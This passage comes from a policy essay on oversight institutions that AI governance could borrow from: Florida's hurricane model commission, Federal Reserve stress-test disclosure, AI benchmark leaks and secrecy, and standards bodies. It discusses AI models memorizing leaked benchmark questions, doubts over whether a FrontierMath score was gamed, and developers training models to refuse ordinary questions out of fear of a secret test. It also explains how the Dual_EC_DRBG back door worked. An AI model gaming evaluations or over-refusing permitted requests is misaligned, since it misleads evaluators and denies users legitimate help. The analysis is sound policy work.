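He then examined premiums in 560 ZIP codes in 2019 and 2021. Homeowners paid more where the accepted models disagreed more, even after he allowed for differences in expected losses, house prices, incomes and population density. The pattern also held when disagreement changed within the same ZIP code. He estimates that 10% less disagreement would have saved a typical homeowner $50 to $90 a year. Insurers may be picking the most favourable model, or they may charge more when they are unsure of the risk, and he cannot tell from his data which explanation is right.

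Weinkle and Pielke (2017), in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, object more broadly that people who want prices to reflect the "true" risk assume both that science can measure it accurately and that the measurement should decide the price. Arguments about what insurance should cost then become technical disputes over models. The objection is persuasive in Florida, where someone has to decide how far to protect homeowners from high prices and how far to protect insurers from insolvency, and no hurricane model can settle that.

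The models' disagreement is a poor reason to abolish the commission. They would disagree without it, and fewer people would know. Heitfield could measure the differences only because the commission makes companies submit comparable results and publishes them. A better response would be to stop insurers from relying on a single model. Florida already lets them use a simple average of several models to set flood insurance rates.

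### Wildfire models and shared software

California now faces a similar problem with wildfires. It used to require insurers to justify their overall rates with past losses, but in December 2024 it began letting them use wildfire models too. The state now reviews those models and plans a public one.

A public model there might help insurers as well as check the regulator's numbers. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024) found in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?* that insurers with simpler pricing methods charge relatively high prices in risky areas or stay out of them. An insurer that can't tell a dangerous house from a safe one tends to attract the customers whose risk it has underestimated, so it raises prices to protect itself. If such insurers could use a good public model, more of them might be willing to compete in those areas.

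Oasis, an open-source framework, lets insurers run catastrophe models from many vendors on one platform, which makes the models easier to compare. Vendors can still keep the workings of their models secret, so someone has to review those separately. Woodwell Climate's *Rebuilding Insurance for a Climate Future* (2025) proposes that the federal government create a standard national model for evaluating private models and insurers' rates. That would extend Florida's check to states that could not afford their own, but if every regulator adopted the same estimate, any error in it would affect them all.

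### Crash ratings and insurers' money

Car safety has a private institution that does something similar and seems to have better incentives. Three insurance associations launched the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and insurers still fund it. It crash-tests new cars in its laboratory and publishes ratings that ordinary buyers can understand. Insurers have little reason to want flattering results, because they pay claims when people crash and save money if carmakers build safer cars.

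Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposes a similar body for AI. He credits the institute with influencing car design and buyers' choices. For example, when carmakers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the institute's tests showed that those models cost more to repair than earlier ones. The institute also changes its tests when carmakers learn to pass them, which an AI body would have to do much more often.

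Frazier admits that car crashes are visible and familiar, while some AI harms might take years to appear. The bigger obstacle is finding someone whose financial interest matches the public's. An AI insurer would have good reason to pay for tests of common, affordable failures, such as a customer-service system that promises refunds by mistake. It would have much less reason to test for catastrophes, because an insurer with $1 billion in assets loses all of it whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, and its policy would probably exclude such claims anyway.

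Frazier also suggests that the largest AI companies could set up a trust to pay for the tests. That would provide steady money, but it would come from organisations that gain from good scores, whereas the car institute is credible because its funders don't. His third option is modelled on a US consumer regulator that gets its budget through the Federal Reserve. It is better because neither AI companies nor annual votes in Congress would control the money.

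Car ratings also work because the buyer is usually in the car when it crashes. A company that buys an AI model may suffer very little if a stranger uses that model to attack a hospital, so it has less reason to pay more for a safer one. The institute's approach is therefore much better suited to assessing the reliability of AI products than catastrophic risk.

### What AI could borrow from Florida

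Florida's system would be easier to copy for catastrophic risk because it does not depend on insurers or customers wanting safety. AI developers already make something like catastrophe models, though usually less numerical, when they estimate who might misuse a system, what the system would let those people do and how much harm would follow. A standing panel could publish a questionnaire about these estimates, send specialists to inspect the confidential details and report which methods it accepts. Unlike a company that redacts its own safety report, the panel would decide what to publish after seeing everything. California could give the panel's decisions legal effect by making developers use accepted methods in the risk summaries that SB 53 requires.

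The public rival would be a model of the risk, not a frontier AI model, which would cost far too much. Suppose a developer assumes that its AI could help 1% of 10,000 would-be attackers carry out a serious cyberattack, while a university team assumes 5%. They would estimate 100 and 500 extra attackers, and anyone could see which assumption to argue about. This model would be much rougher than the formal world models ARIA hoped to build, but also much cheaper, and nobody would have to agree on it before it became useful.

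The universities in Florida could start from a public record of storms. A university modeling AI risk would need to know what the best systems can do, how often their safeguards fail and how people try to misuse them. Developers hold most of that information. Unless they had a duty to share it, the public model would have to rely on voluntary disclosure by the companies it was meant to check.

The lack of past losses is a more serious obstacle. *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* (Pielke, Dowton and colleagues) proposed testing hurricane models against past losses, adjusted for changes in society since each storm. No comparable record exists for catastrophic AI failures. Developers could collect plenty of data on small incidents, but estimating the risk of a disaster from those alone would repeat the mistake insurers made before Andrew. Unlike hurricanes,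 attackers also change their methods when defences improve.

Florida's accepted hurricane models still produce widely different estimates despite more than 150 years of storm records, so estimates of AI catastrophe would probably differ by much more. A panel could reasonably certify that a developer's calculation follows from its assumptions, uses the right test results and leaves out no obvious danger. It should not certify the final probability, and it should publish the range of estimates across all the models it accepts, so that a developer can't present the lowest one as the official figure.

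## The Federal Reserve's stress tests: whether to publish the test

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, writes its own risk models, whereas Florida's commission examines models written by private companies. The Fed runs its models on the country's largest banks every year and uses the results to set how much capital each bank must hold. For most of the tests' history, it kept much of the models secret so that banks could not tailor their business to them. Bank lobby groups sued over this in 2024, and by December 2026 they had got most of what they wanted. Designers of AI tests face a similar choice about whether to publish their questions, which would let anyone check them but would also let AI developers prepare for them.

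### How an imagined recession sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can survive a bad recession and keep lending.

The tests began in 2009, when nobody outside the large banks could tell how much those banks might lose on mortgages. Michael Barr (2025), who was then at the Treasury and is now a Federal Reserve governor, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that investors assumed the worst, which made it harder for banks to raise money. The government tested 19 institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected, published each result, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Nine of the ten raised their share privately. Barr adds that public money backing the banks played a big role in this success, so publishing the results might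 not have calmed investors by itself.

Each test combines a scenario, an invented path for the economy, with models that work out what that path would do to a particular bank (Money and Banking, *Transparent stress tests?*). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). Banks (32 in 2026) give the Fed detailed data on their loans. The Fed runs its models on the data and publishes a result for each bank.

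Since 2020 that result has fed into a formula. Each bank must hold a "stress capital buffer" on top of the ordinary minimum:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\,(2.5\%,\ \text{fall in capital ratio} + \text{a year's planned dividends}).$$

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of loans, half mortgages and half commercial property loans. Its capital ratio is 12%. (Real ratios weight each loan by its risk, which this example leaves out.) The Fed's models predict that in the imagined recession the bank would lose 4% of the mortgages and 14% of the commercial property loans, a total of $9 billion, and would earn $5 billion from the rest of its business. Its capital would fall by $4 billion and its ratio by 4 points. The bank also plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, which adds 0.5 points, so its buffer is 4.5%. The ordinary minimum is also 4.5%, so the bank needs $9 billion of capital.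 If its capital drops below that, it has to limit its dividends and bonuses.

Now suppose the Fed revises its model and puts the loss on commercial property at 16%. The predicted loss grows by $1 billion, and so does the capital the bank needs, although the bank has not changed anything. If the model is secret, the bank cannot tell whether the new figure reflects better evidence or a mistake.

Large banks' capital ratios have risen from roughly 5% to 12% or more since the financial crisis. Barr says the stress test contributed directly. That is plausible, but other capital rules also became stricter in those years, so the increase alone doesn't show how much the test contributed.

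### From the lawsuit to published models

Until 2020 the Fed could stop a bank from paying dividends if it thought the bank planned badly, even when the bank had enough capital in the test. Banks called this subjective, and the Fed replaced it with the formula. This made the test more predictable but easier to challenge in court. US agencies must normally let the public comment on a rule before adopting it, and a model that sets a bank's legal minimum capital looks much more like a rule than a supervisor's judgement does.

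Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its stress-test models. In 2019 it began to publish certain equations, the key variables and the models' results for hypothetical loans, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). The banks wanted it to publish the rest. On 23 December 2024 the Fed promised to seek comment on significant changes to the tests, citing the "evolving legal landscape" in its announcement, *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024). The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups still sued the next day. They said they supported the capital buffer and the use of stress tests to set it, and objected only to the process, according to American Banker's *Banks sue Fed over stress tests*.

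In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish all its stress test models for comment, along with its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records five comments on the scenarios. In one letter, several industry associations welcomed the greater openness but complained that the Fed would still have "inordinate discretion", according to SIFMA's *Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios Improve Transparency*.

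The Fed kept every bank's buffer at its existing level while it considered public comments on the models. Barr (2026), who voted against this, called those levels outdated in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* and said the freeze showed how public comment makes a test stagnate. The 2026 test went ahead, but its results did not change the buffers. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. The banks may have become stronger, but Barr had described the proposed scenario as one of the milder ones the Fed has used.

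The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Barr cast the only dissenting vote. The Fed will now ask for comments every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the rules to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total, according to the Brazilian news site TNOnline.

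Hill (2026) reported in *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* that the bank groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December. The groups said the Fed now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). They also suggested improvements to the model for income from credit cards, investment banking and wealth management.

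### Due process, gaming and crowded trades

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for publication on grounds of fairness, saying that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny" (regreport.info, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency*, 2025). The banking lawyer Guynn had gone further in a 2019 paper, arguing that the Fed should disclose everything about its tests unless secrecy prevented a specific and serious harm, such as a financial panic, or encouraged firms to share confidential information. He warned that the Fed would eventually lose its political legitimacy and its independence if it did not.

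This is a strong argument, and it doesn't apply only to bankers. An economist who thinks the Fed underestimates losses on office buildings can't make that case properly without seeing how the Fed calculates them.

Barr's main objection is that full disclosure amounts to handing out the exam questions in advance. In the worked example, the models apply a 14% loss to every commercial property loan. Suppose the bank sees this in the published models, and knows from its own records that loans on old office blocks would lose 24%. Those loans also pay more interest. If the bank moves $10 billion into them from ordinary property loans, its true loss in a recession rises by $1 billion, while its test result stays the same.

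Banks have already done similar things. In the late 2010s, Barr says, some bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. On paper, these reduced some banks' losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. Gaming is therefore a real danger, but keeping the models partly secret didn't prevent it, because the banks only needed to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession.

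A bank that increases its exposure to old offices because the model is lenient about them risks its own shareholders' money, but if all 32 banks do so, they all make the same losses at the same time. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warns of this crowding and of a "model monoculture", in which banks put less work into their own risk models and concentrate on the Fed's, so nobody looks for the risks the Fed has missed. The damage would be slow to show up in the test because the test does not count the harm that failing banks do to one another.

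Barr also expects public comments to push capital requirements steadily down, because banks will object to the parts of a model that overestimate their losses and say nothing about the parts that underestimate them. This would be a form of capture, because anyone may comment but banks have much more reason to. Five comments on one set of scenarios are too few to show whether he is right.

He thought that the proposals had already started the decline. By his account, the new models for lending, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about $115 billion. The Fed said that changes to its model for forecasting banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new version of that model relies partly on the industry's own estimates. The next few years should show whether Barr or the Fed was right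 about the level of capital requirements, but only a serious recession would show whether the published test had missed important risks.

Barr's alternative was to set capital buffers with a fixed rule, open to public comment, instead of the stress test. The Fed could then keep its models private, try several unusual scenarios each year and still publish how each bank did. A fixed rule would fit individual banks less well. But the change would have answered most of the due process complaint, because a secret test is much easier to defend when failing it leads to closer supervision rather than an automatic penalty.

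### When to reveal part of a model

Secrecy has a drawback that Barr says less about. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) built a mathematical model in which a bank that knows the regulator's model games it, but a bank that doesn't may avoid investments that would be good for society for fear of failing the test.

A simplified example (not theirs) shows how both can happen. Suppose there are 100 kinds of loan, and the Fed's model treats 50 of them leniently and 50 harshly. A bank gains $60 million from making a loan that the model treats leniently. If the model treats it harshly, the bank has to raise extra capital and loses $100 million overall. When the model is secret, every kind of loan looks the same to the bank, and its expected gain is

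$$0.5 \times 60 - 0.5 \times 100 = -20 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The bank makes none of the loans, including sound ones to small businesses. If the Fed publishes the whole model, the bank makes the 50 kinds of loan that the model treats leniently, and will be especially keen on any where the leniency is a mistake.

The Fed could encourage lending by making the secret test easier. If the model treated 70 kinds leniently, the expected gain would be $12 million, but more dangerous loans would get through. Or it could reveal part of the model. Suppose it names the 25 kinds that the model treats most harshly and says nothing about the other 75. Of those, 50 are lenient, so the bank now expects

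$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 60 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 100 \approx 7 \text{ million dollars}$$

from each and is willing to make all of them. It still doesn't know where the model is too soft, so it can't concentrate on those loans.

This is a cutoff rule, because the Fed reveals everything on one side of a line. Leitner and Williams find that such rules are the best of the simpler kinds of disclosure, although more complicated rules can do better. Making the test easier can remove the bank's excessive caution without any disclosure, but some disclosure may still be best if banks have a large appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. Their argument supports something like the Fed's partial disclosure of 2019 more than either complete secrecy or the 2026 rules. But we can't tell from it how large the two dangers are in practice, and the right policy depends on that.

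Secrecy also gives less protection if banks can predict the results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared four early rounds of tests and found that the losses projected in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took part in both. A bank could therefore use the previous year's published results to predict fairly well how it would do relative to others, without seeing the equations. They concluded that the tests were becoming less informative and recommended more varied scenarios.

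Both sides can use this finding. If the results were already so predictable, publishing the models reveals less than Barr fears. But the finding also suggests that tests become stale even without public comment, and a slow yearly consultation could make this worse. It has limits, too. If the Fed's models had made every bank's losses 50% larger in 2014, the correlation would still have been perfect, but every bank would have needed more capital. And last year's result only shows a bank how the model treats the loans it already has. To game the test, the bank needs to know how the model would treat loans it might buy, which the published coefficients would show.

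### AI tests that leak and AI tests that outsiders can't check

An AI developer can game a published test by accident, because the questions tend to end up in its training data, whereas a bank has to do it deliberately.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model gets a description of a bug and has to fix the code, and automated tests check the fix. For about a year and a half, most developers used the score to advertise their models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. Frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

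That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the problems that OpenAI did not examine. A model that scores above 84% must have passed some of the faulty checks. It may have done so by luck or because it had memorized the particular repair that the check was written for. At that level, a higher score could easily reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

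Publishing the problems allowed the leak but also let people find the faults. In 2024 OpenAI had paid experienced programmers to screen these problems, and they missed many of the bad checks. Researchers outside the company could also have found them, and anyone can now examine the problems and dispute OpenAI's audit. That matters because OpenAI competes on the same benchmark and has an interest in which tests people take seriously.

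Epoch AI, a research organisation, took the opposite approach with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. It kept nearly all of the problems private so that they would not leak. The following month OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, whereas no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

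OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that a contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

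The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had released a different version from the one it tested in December and had used more computing power in its own test. But outsiders couldn't check whether it had cheated, because they had neither the problems nor OpenAI's training data. They had to rely on a private promise between the test's maker and OpenAI, which had funded the test and whose score was in doubt.

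The secrecy probably also helped errors to survive. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. With an error rate that high, an expert who checked ten problems chosen at random would have had a chance of only

$$0.58^{10} \approx 0.4\%$$

of picking ten sound ones. The expert might still have overlooked the errors, since research mathematics is hard to check. But many more people would have had the chance to notice them if the problems had been public.

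Scale AI tried a compromise with SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems that it released in 2025. It published some of the problems, kept others back, and took a third group from the private code of start-ups. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in 2026 as well. Outsiders can repeat that kind of audit on the published problems, but they depend on Scale AI for the rest. Meta, another AI developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025.

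### What to publish, and who could vouch for the rest

Most of what outsiders need to know about an AI test doesn't help anyone cheat on it. The test's makers can publish how they chose the questions, how they score the answers, who paid for the work, who has seen the questions and how often the answer key turned out to be wrong. Disclosing FrontierMath's funding on the first day, for example, would not have leaked any problems. The questions and answers may need to stay secret, but only while the test is in use. After that, its makers can publish them, unless they are dangerous in themselves, as many questions about biological weapons are.

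A test's makers can also measure leaks by dividing the questions at random into a public half and a hidden half. Suppose each half has 200 questions, and a model gets 80% of the public ones right but 60% of the hidden ones. Chance alone would normally produce a gap of less than about nine points, so a 20-point gap is good evidence that the model had seen the public half. This works only if the division was random and the developer had no access to the hidden half.

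Someone independent therefore has to look at the hidden half. A team like Florida's visiting specialists could do this, provided that AI developers neither chose nor paid its members. It would check a random sample of questions and answers, confirm who has had access to them, and publish the error rate but not the questions. It could also hear appeals in confidence from developers that thought their model had failed because of a faulty question. This would give developers much of the due process that the banks wanted without showing them the rest of the test.

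Leitner and Williams's warning about excessive caution also applies to AI tests. If a developer knows only that a secret test will check whether its model helps people make biological weapons, it may train the model to refuse ordinary questions from students and doctors. The evaluators could prevent much of this by publishing a clear description of what kinds of help count as dangerous, with a few examples, while keeping the actual questions secret.

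Evaluators would also need to change the questions often. If every developer trains its models to pass the same test, the models may all have the same weaknesses in whatever the test leaves out, just as banks might all put their money into old offices. Evaluators should start with more secrecy than they expect to need, because they can publish a hidden question later but, as Barr said of the Fed's models, can't take back one they have published.

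## Technical standards: who writes the rules for checking AI

Someone has to decide what an AI test should measure and what counts as passing before anyone can decide whether to publish it. Most industries settle such questions with technical standards, documents that set out an agreed way to make, measure or check something. A standard can cover a product, the way a company manages its work or, as with AEF-1, the conditions under which outside evaluators test AI models. Most standards are voluntary, at least at first.

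### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Customers often make a standard binding by putting it into their contracts. When US government agencies buy encryption to protect sensitive data, for example, they need a product that an accredited laboratory has tested against the government's standards. Companies that comply to win this business often sell the same product to other customers.

A law can have a similar effect without making the standard compulsory. Since the 1980s, the EU has generally put broad product safety goals into law and left the details to private standards bodies. For example, the law might require that toys do not poison children, while a standard explains how to measure the chemicals in them. If the European Commission accepts the standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard". Companies that follow it get a "presumption of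 conformity", meaning authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless someone shows otherwise.

Companies may comply in some other way, but then they have to prove it. Suppose following the standard costs €300,000. A company's own method costs only €200,000, but there is a 10% chance that a regulator will reject it and delay a product for long enough to lose €5 million. The expected cost of the company's own method is

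$$200{,}000 + 0.1 \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 700{,}000 \text{ euros},$$

so the company follows the standard. Whoever wrote it has in practice written much of the law.

### Individuals, companies and countries

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) wrote many of the internet's basic rules and published the standard for Certificate Transparency. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and participants represent themselves rather than their employers. The chair of each group looks for "rough consensus" instead of holding a vote, and sometimes asks people in the room to hum for or against a proposal.

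Under rough consensus, as Pete Resnick explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), a group has to address every objection but doesn't have to satisfy everyone who objects. If five people raise a serious technical problem and nobody has an answer, there is no rough consensus, even with a hundred supporters. Judging consensus gives the chair a lot of power, so participants can appeal against the chair's decisions. A committee drawn by lot from regular participants chooses most of the IETF's leaders.

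Other bodies have organisations as members, mostly companies, and often charge them a fee. The founders can gain a lasting advantage if they control the procedures. At the Alliance for OpenUSD (2026), an industry group for 3D graphics, a steering committee approves the procedures that bind all participants.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, work through national standards bodies. Each gathers experts, mostly from its own country's industry, universities and public bodies, who agree on a national position. Drafts normally go out for public comment. In August 2026 ETSI, another European standards body, sent 17 draft cybersecurity standards to 41 organisations and gave the public between one and three months to respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026).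 Companies have their own votes at ETSI, but since 2022 EU law has required national bodies to make the main decisions on standards requested by the European Commission.

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for AI recruitment tools. It has to decide whether developers must publish how often their tools reject qualified women and qualified men. Twelve companies say publishing these rates would cost too much. Three universities and two charities reply that outsiders could not detect bias without them.

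Under the IETF's approach, the companies could not win by numbers alone. The chair would ask whether anyone had answered the point about detecting bias, perhaps by suggesting a cheaper method. If nobody had, there would be no consensus for leaving the requirement out. There might be none for including it either, and the group could be stuck for years. In a membership body with majority voting, the requirement would lose by 12 votes to 5, or by 12 to 3 if the charities couldn't afford to join. With national delegations, the result would depend on where the organisations were based. A company with offices in ten countries can send staff to ten national committees, while a small charity can probably influence only one.

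The IETF's approach looks the fairest of these, but it still favours people who have time to take part. Most regular participants work for technology companies, which pay them to read hundreds of emails and travel to meetings. Volunteers have the same right to object but much less opportunity to do so.

### The weakened random-number generator

Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them can work out the secret keys. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four ways of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects the US government's communications and spies on those of others.

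The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of one of its coordinates, then uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which $P = dQ$. Then

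$$d \times (sQ) = s \times (dQ) = sP,$$

so that person can work out the next secret number from a single output and predict everything that follows. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, but a computer can quickly try all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possibilities. The standard gave official values for *P* and *Q* without explaining where they came from.

NIST had published a draft for comment, and Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, replied that the output was slightly predictable even to someone who didn't know *d*. NIST adopted the method anyway. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference how *d* would work as a back door. Many experts avoided the method after that, especially since it was very slow.

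The method nevertheless stayed in the standard for years. NIST did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers had reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and formally removed it in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products, and that the NSA had then used early adoption of the method to argue for NIST's approval. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products, and nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows *d*.

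The weakness also helped people other than its presumed authors. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one, which would have let whoever did it decrypt Juniper customers' traffic.

Openness let outsiders find the back door about 14 months after publication, using only the text of the standard, but it gave them no power to make NIST act. NIST had relied on the NSA because the NSA had far more cryptographers, and in 2014 NIST's outside reviewers urged it to build up its own expertise. A committee on AI risk would similarly depend on AI developers if only their staff understood the tests.

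### The vote on copy protection

Everyone acted openly in the dispute at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the main standards for web pages. Staff from Google, Microsoft and Netflix had drafted Encrypted Media Extensions, a shared method for browsers to pass protected video to decryption software whose workings are secret.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that belonged to W3C, objected. US law lets companies sue people who bypass copy protection, which can deter researchers who look for security flaws and people who adapt videos for disabled viewers. The group proposed a compromise in which W3C's members would promise not to use such laws against people doing such legitimate work. W3C did not make the promise a condition of the standard.

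Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and then W3C's director, approved the standard in July 2017. Opponents forced an appeal, the first in W3C's history. In the vote that September, 108 members supported the standard, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The Electronic Frontier Foundation resigned the same day.

Whether the process failed depends on what people expect from it. Berners-Lee argued that video companies would use copy protection anyway, and that doing so inside the browser was better for users' privacy than sending them to separate apps. The main browsers had already built the feature in, so a vote against it would not have removed it (browser makers have much the same power over certificates). The open process let critics read the drafts, argue in public and appeal, but few of the researchers and viewers whom the feature would harm were members, so few could vote. Councils at W3C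 now decide formal objections instead of a single director, but voting still requires membership.

A standard for checking AI could have the same gap. It might describe the developer's own tests well but give no protection to an independent researcher whom the developer threatens to sue for probing its safeguards.

### Europe's late AI standards

The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or help run critical infrastructure. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, which missed the deadline by a long way.

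On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Companies that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). Almost 18 months after standards on all ten subjects were due, only one subject had a standard with legal effect. That subject is also among the easier ones to agree on, because a quality management system consists largely of written procedures and clear responsibilities. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its AI much more easily than they can judge whether the tests are any good.

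The delay has changed the law. Duties for recruitment, credit and similar uses will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts from August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but chose fixed dates. The Commission had originally wanted the timetable to depend partly on when the standards were ready. Fixed dates are better, because companies on the committee could otherwise have postponed their own legal duties by drafting slowly. If more standards arrive late, companies will have to prove compliance in other ways, or the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

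In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC also tried to save time by letting some drafts skip the final vote if national bodies had approved them at the public comment stage, and by having small groups finish the most delayed texts. This was understandable, but it gave critics less time and fewer chances to change the standards.

For some systems, the standards also affect who does the conformity assessment, the check that a product or organisation meets the requirements of a standard or law. Developers of most high-risk systems may do this themselves. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards (or the Commission's own specifications), and otherwise need an independent assessor. A weak standard for these systems would therefore lower the requirements and also let developers avoid independent assessment.

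JTC 21's current work includes little on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The Act would give harmonised standards for general-purpose models the same legal effect, but until such standards exist, model makers can rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice.

### Who sits on the European committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias Baked In*, a study of JTC 21's membership. Of the 143 members it counted, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

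CEN and CENELEC defend their system as open and based on consensus. They emphasise that experts join the committee through national bodies, that national delegations cast the votes, and that consumer groups and trade unions can take part. The EU pays some of those groups to do so.

The count does not prove capture, because small and large firms often want different things and some consultants know more about testing than all the other participants. But national votes are only a partial safeguard, since companies also sit on the national committees that decide how to vote. The choice of wording matters at least as much as the final vote, because if nobody proposes that developers publish separate error rates for women and men, no delegation can vote for it.

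The AI Act gives civil society one formal place of its own, the Advisory Forum, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission named the forum's members in June 2026, and their remit includes standards, according to ALLAI (2026), whose president joined the forum. The forum can advise on standards but does not draft them or vote on them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum chose its co-chairs, one for commercial and one for non-commercial interests, and adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November. That was four weeks after the Commission announced the first standard.

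Later that month, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She can press the Commission publicly but cannot force it to act.

### Reading standards that have legal effect

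People need to read a standard to criticise it, but standards bodies normally charge for copies. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the bodies that owned them.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. It also found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because citizens may need to read the standards to find out whether a product complies with the law.

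The ruling was only about a request for documents, and the court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards have since gone to court over the Commission's disclosure of standards that contain their text. They are concerned about funding. If sales pay for the committees' staff and everyone can read the standards for free, someone else has to pay, and large companies would be the most willing. Public money would be safer.

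The case also concerned finished standards. Someone who reads EN 18286 can see what it requires, but not which safeguards the committee rejected or who argued against them.

### Appia and reusable evidence

The Appia Foundation intends to write more detailed criteria for checking AI. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source software projects, launched it on 17 June. Its 13 founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

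Appia plans to publish specifications in two layers, one explaining what existing laws and standards require and the other explaining how to assess whether a system meets those requirements. According to Nemko Digital (2026), a founding member whose parent company tests and certifies products, the specifications should establish which part of an AI system an assessor is examining, who is responsible for it and what a good result looks like.

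Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses the example of a recruitment tool to show why this might help. One company makes the language model, another adapts it to judge applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's software, and the employer chooses the settings. If an auditor asks for evidence, or a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, it may be unclear who should answer.

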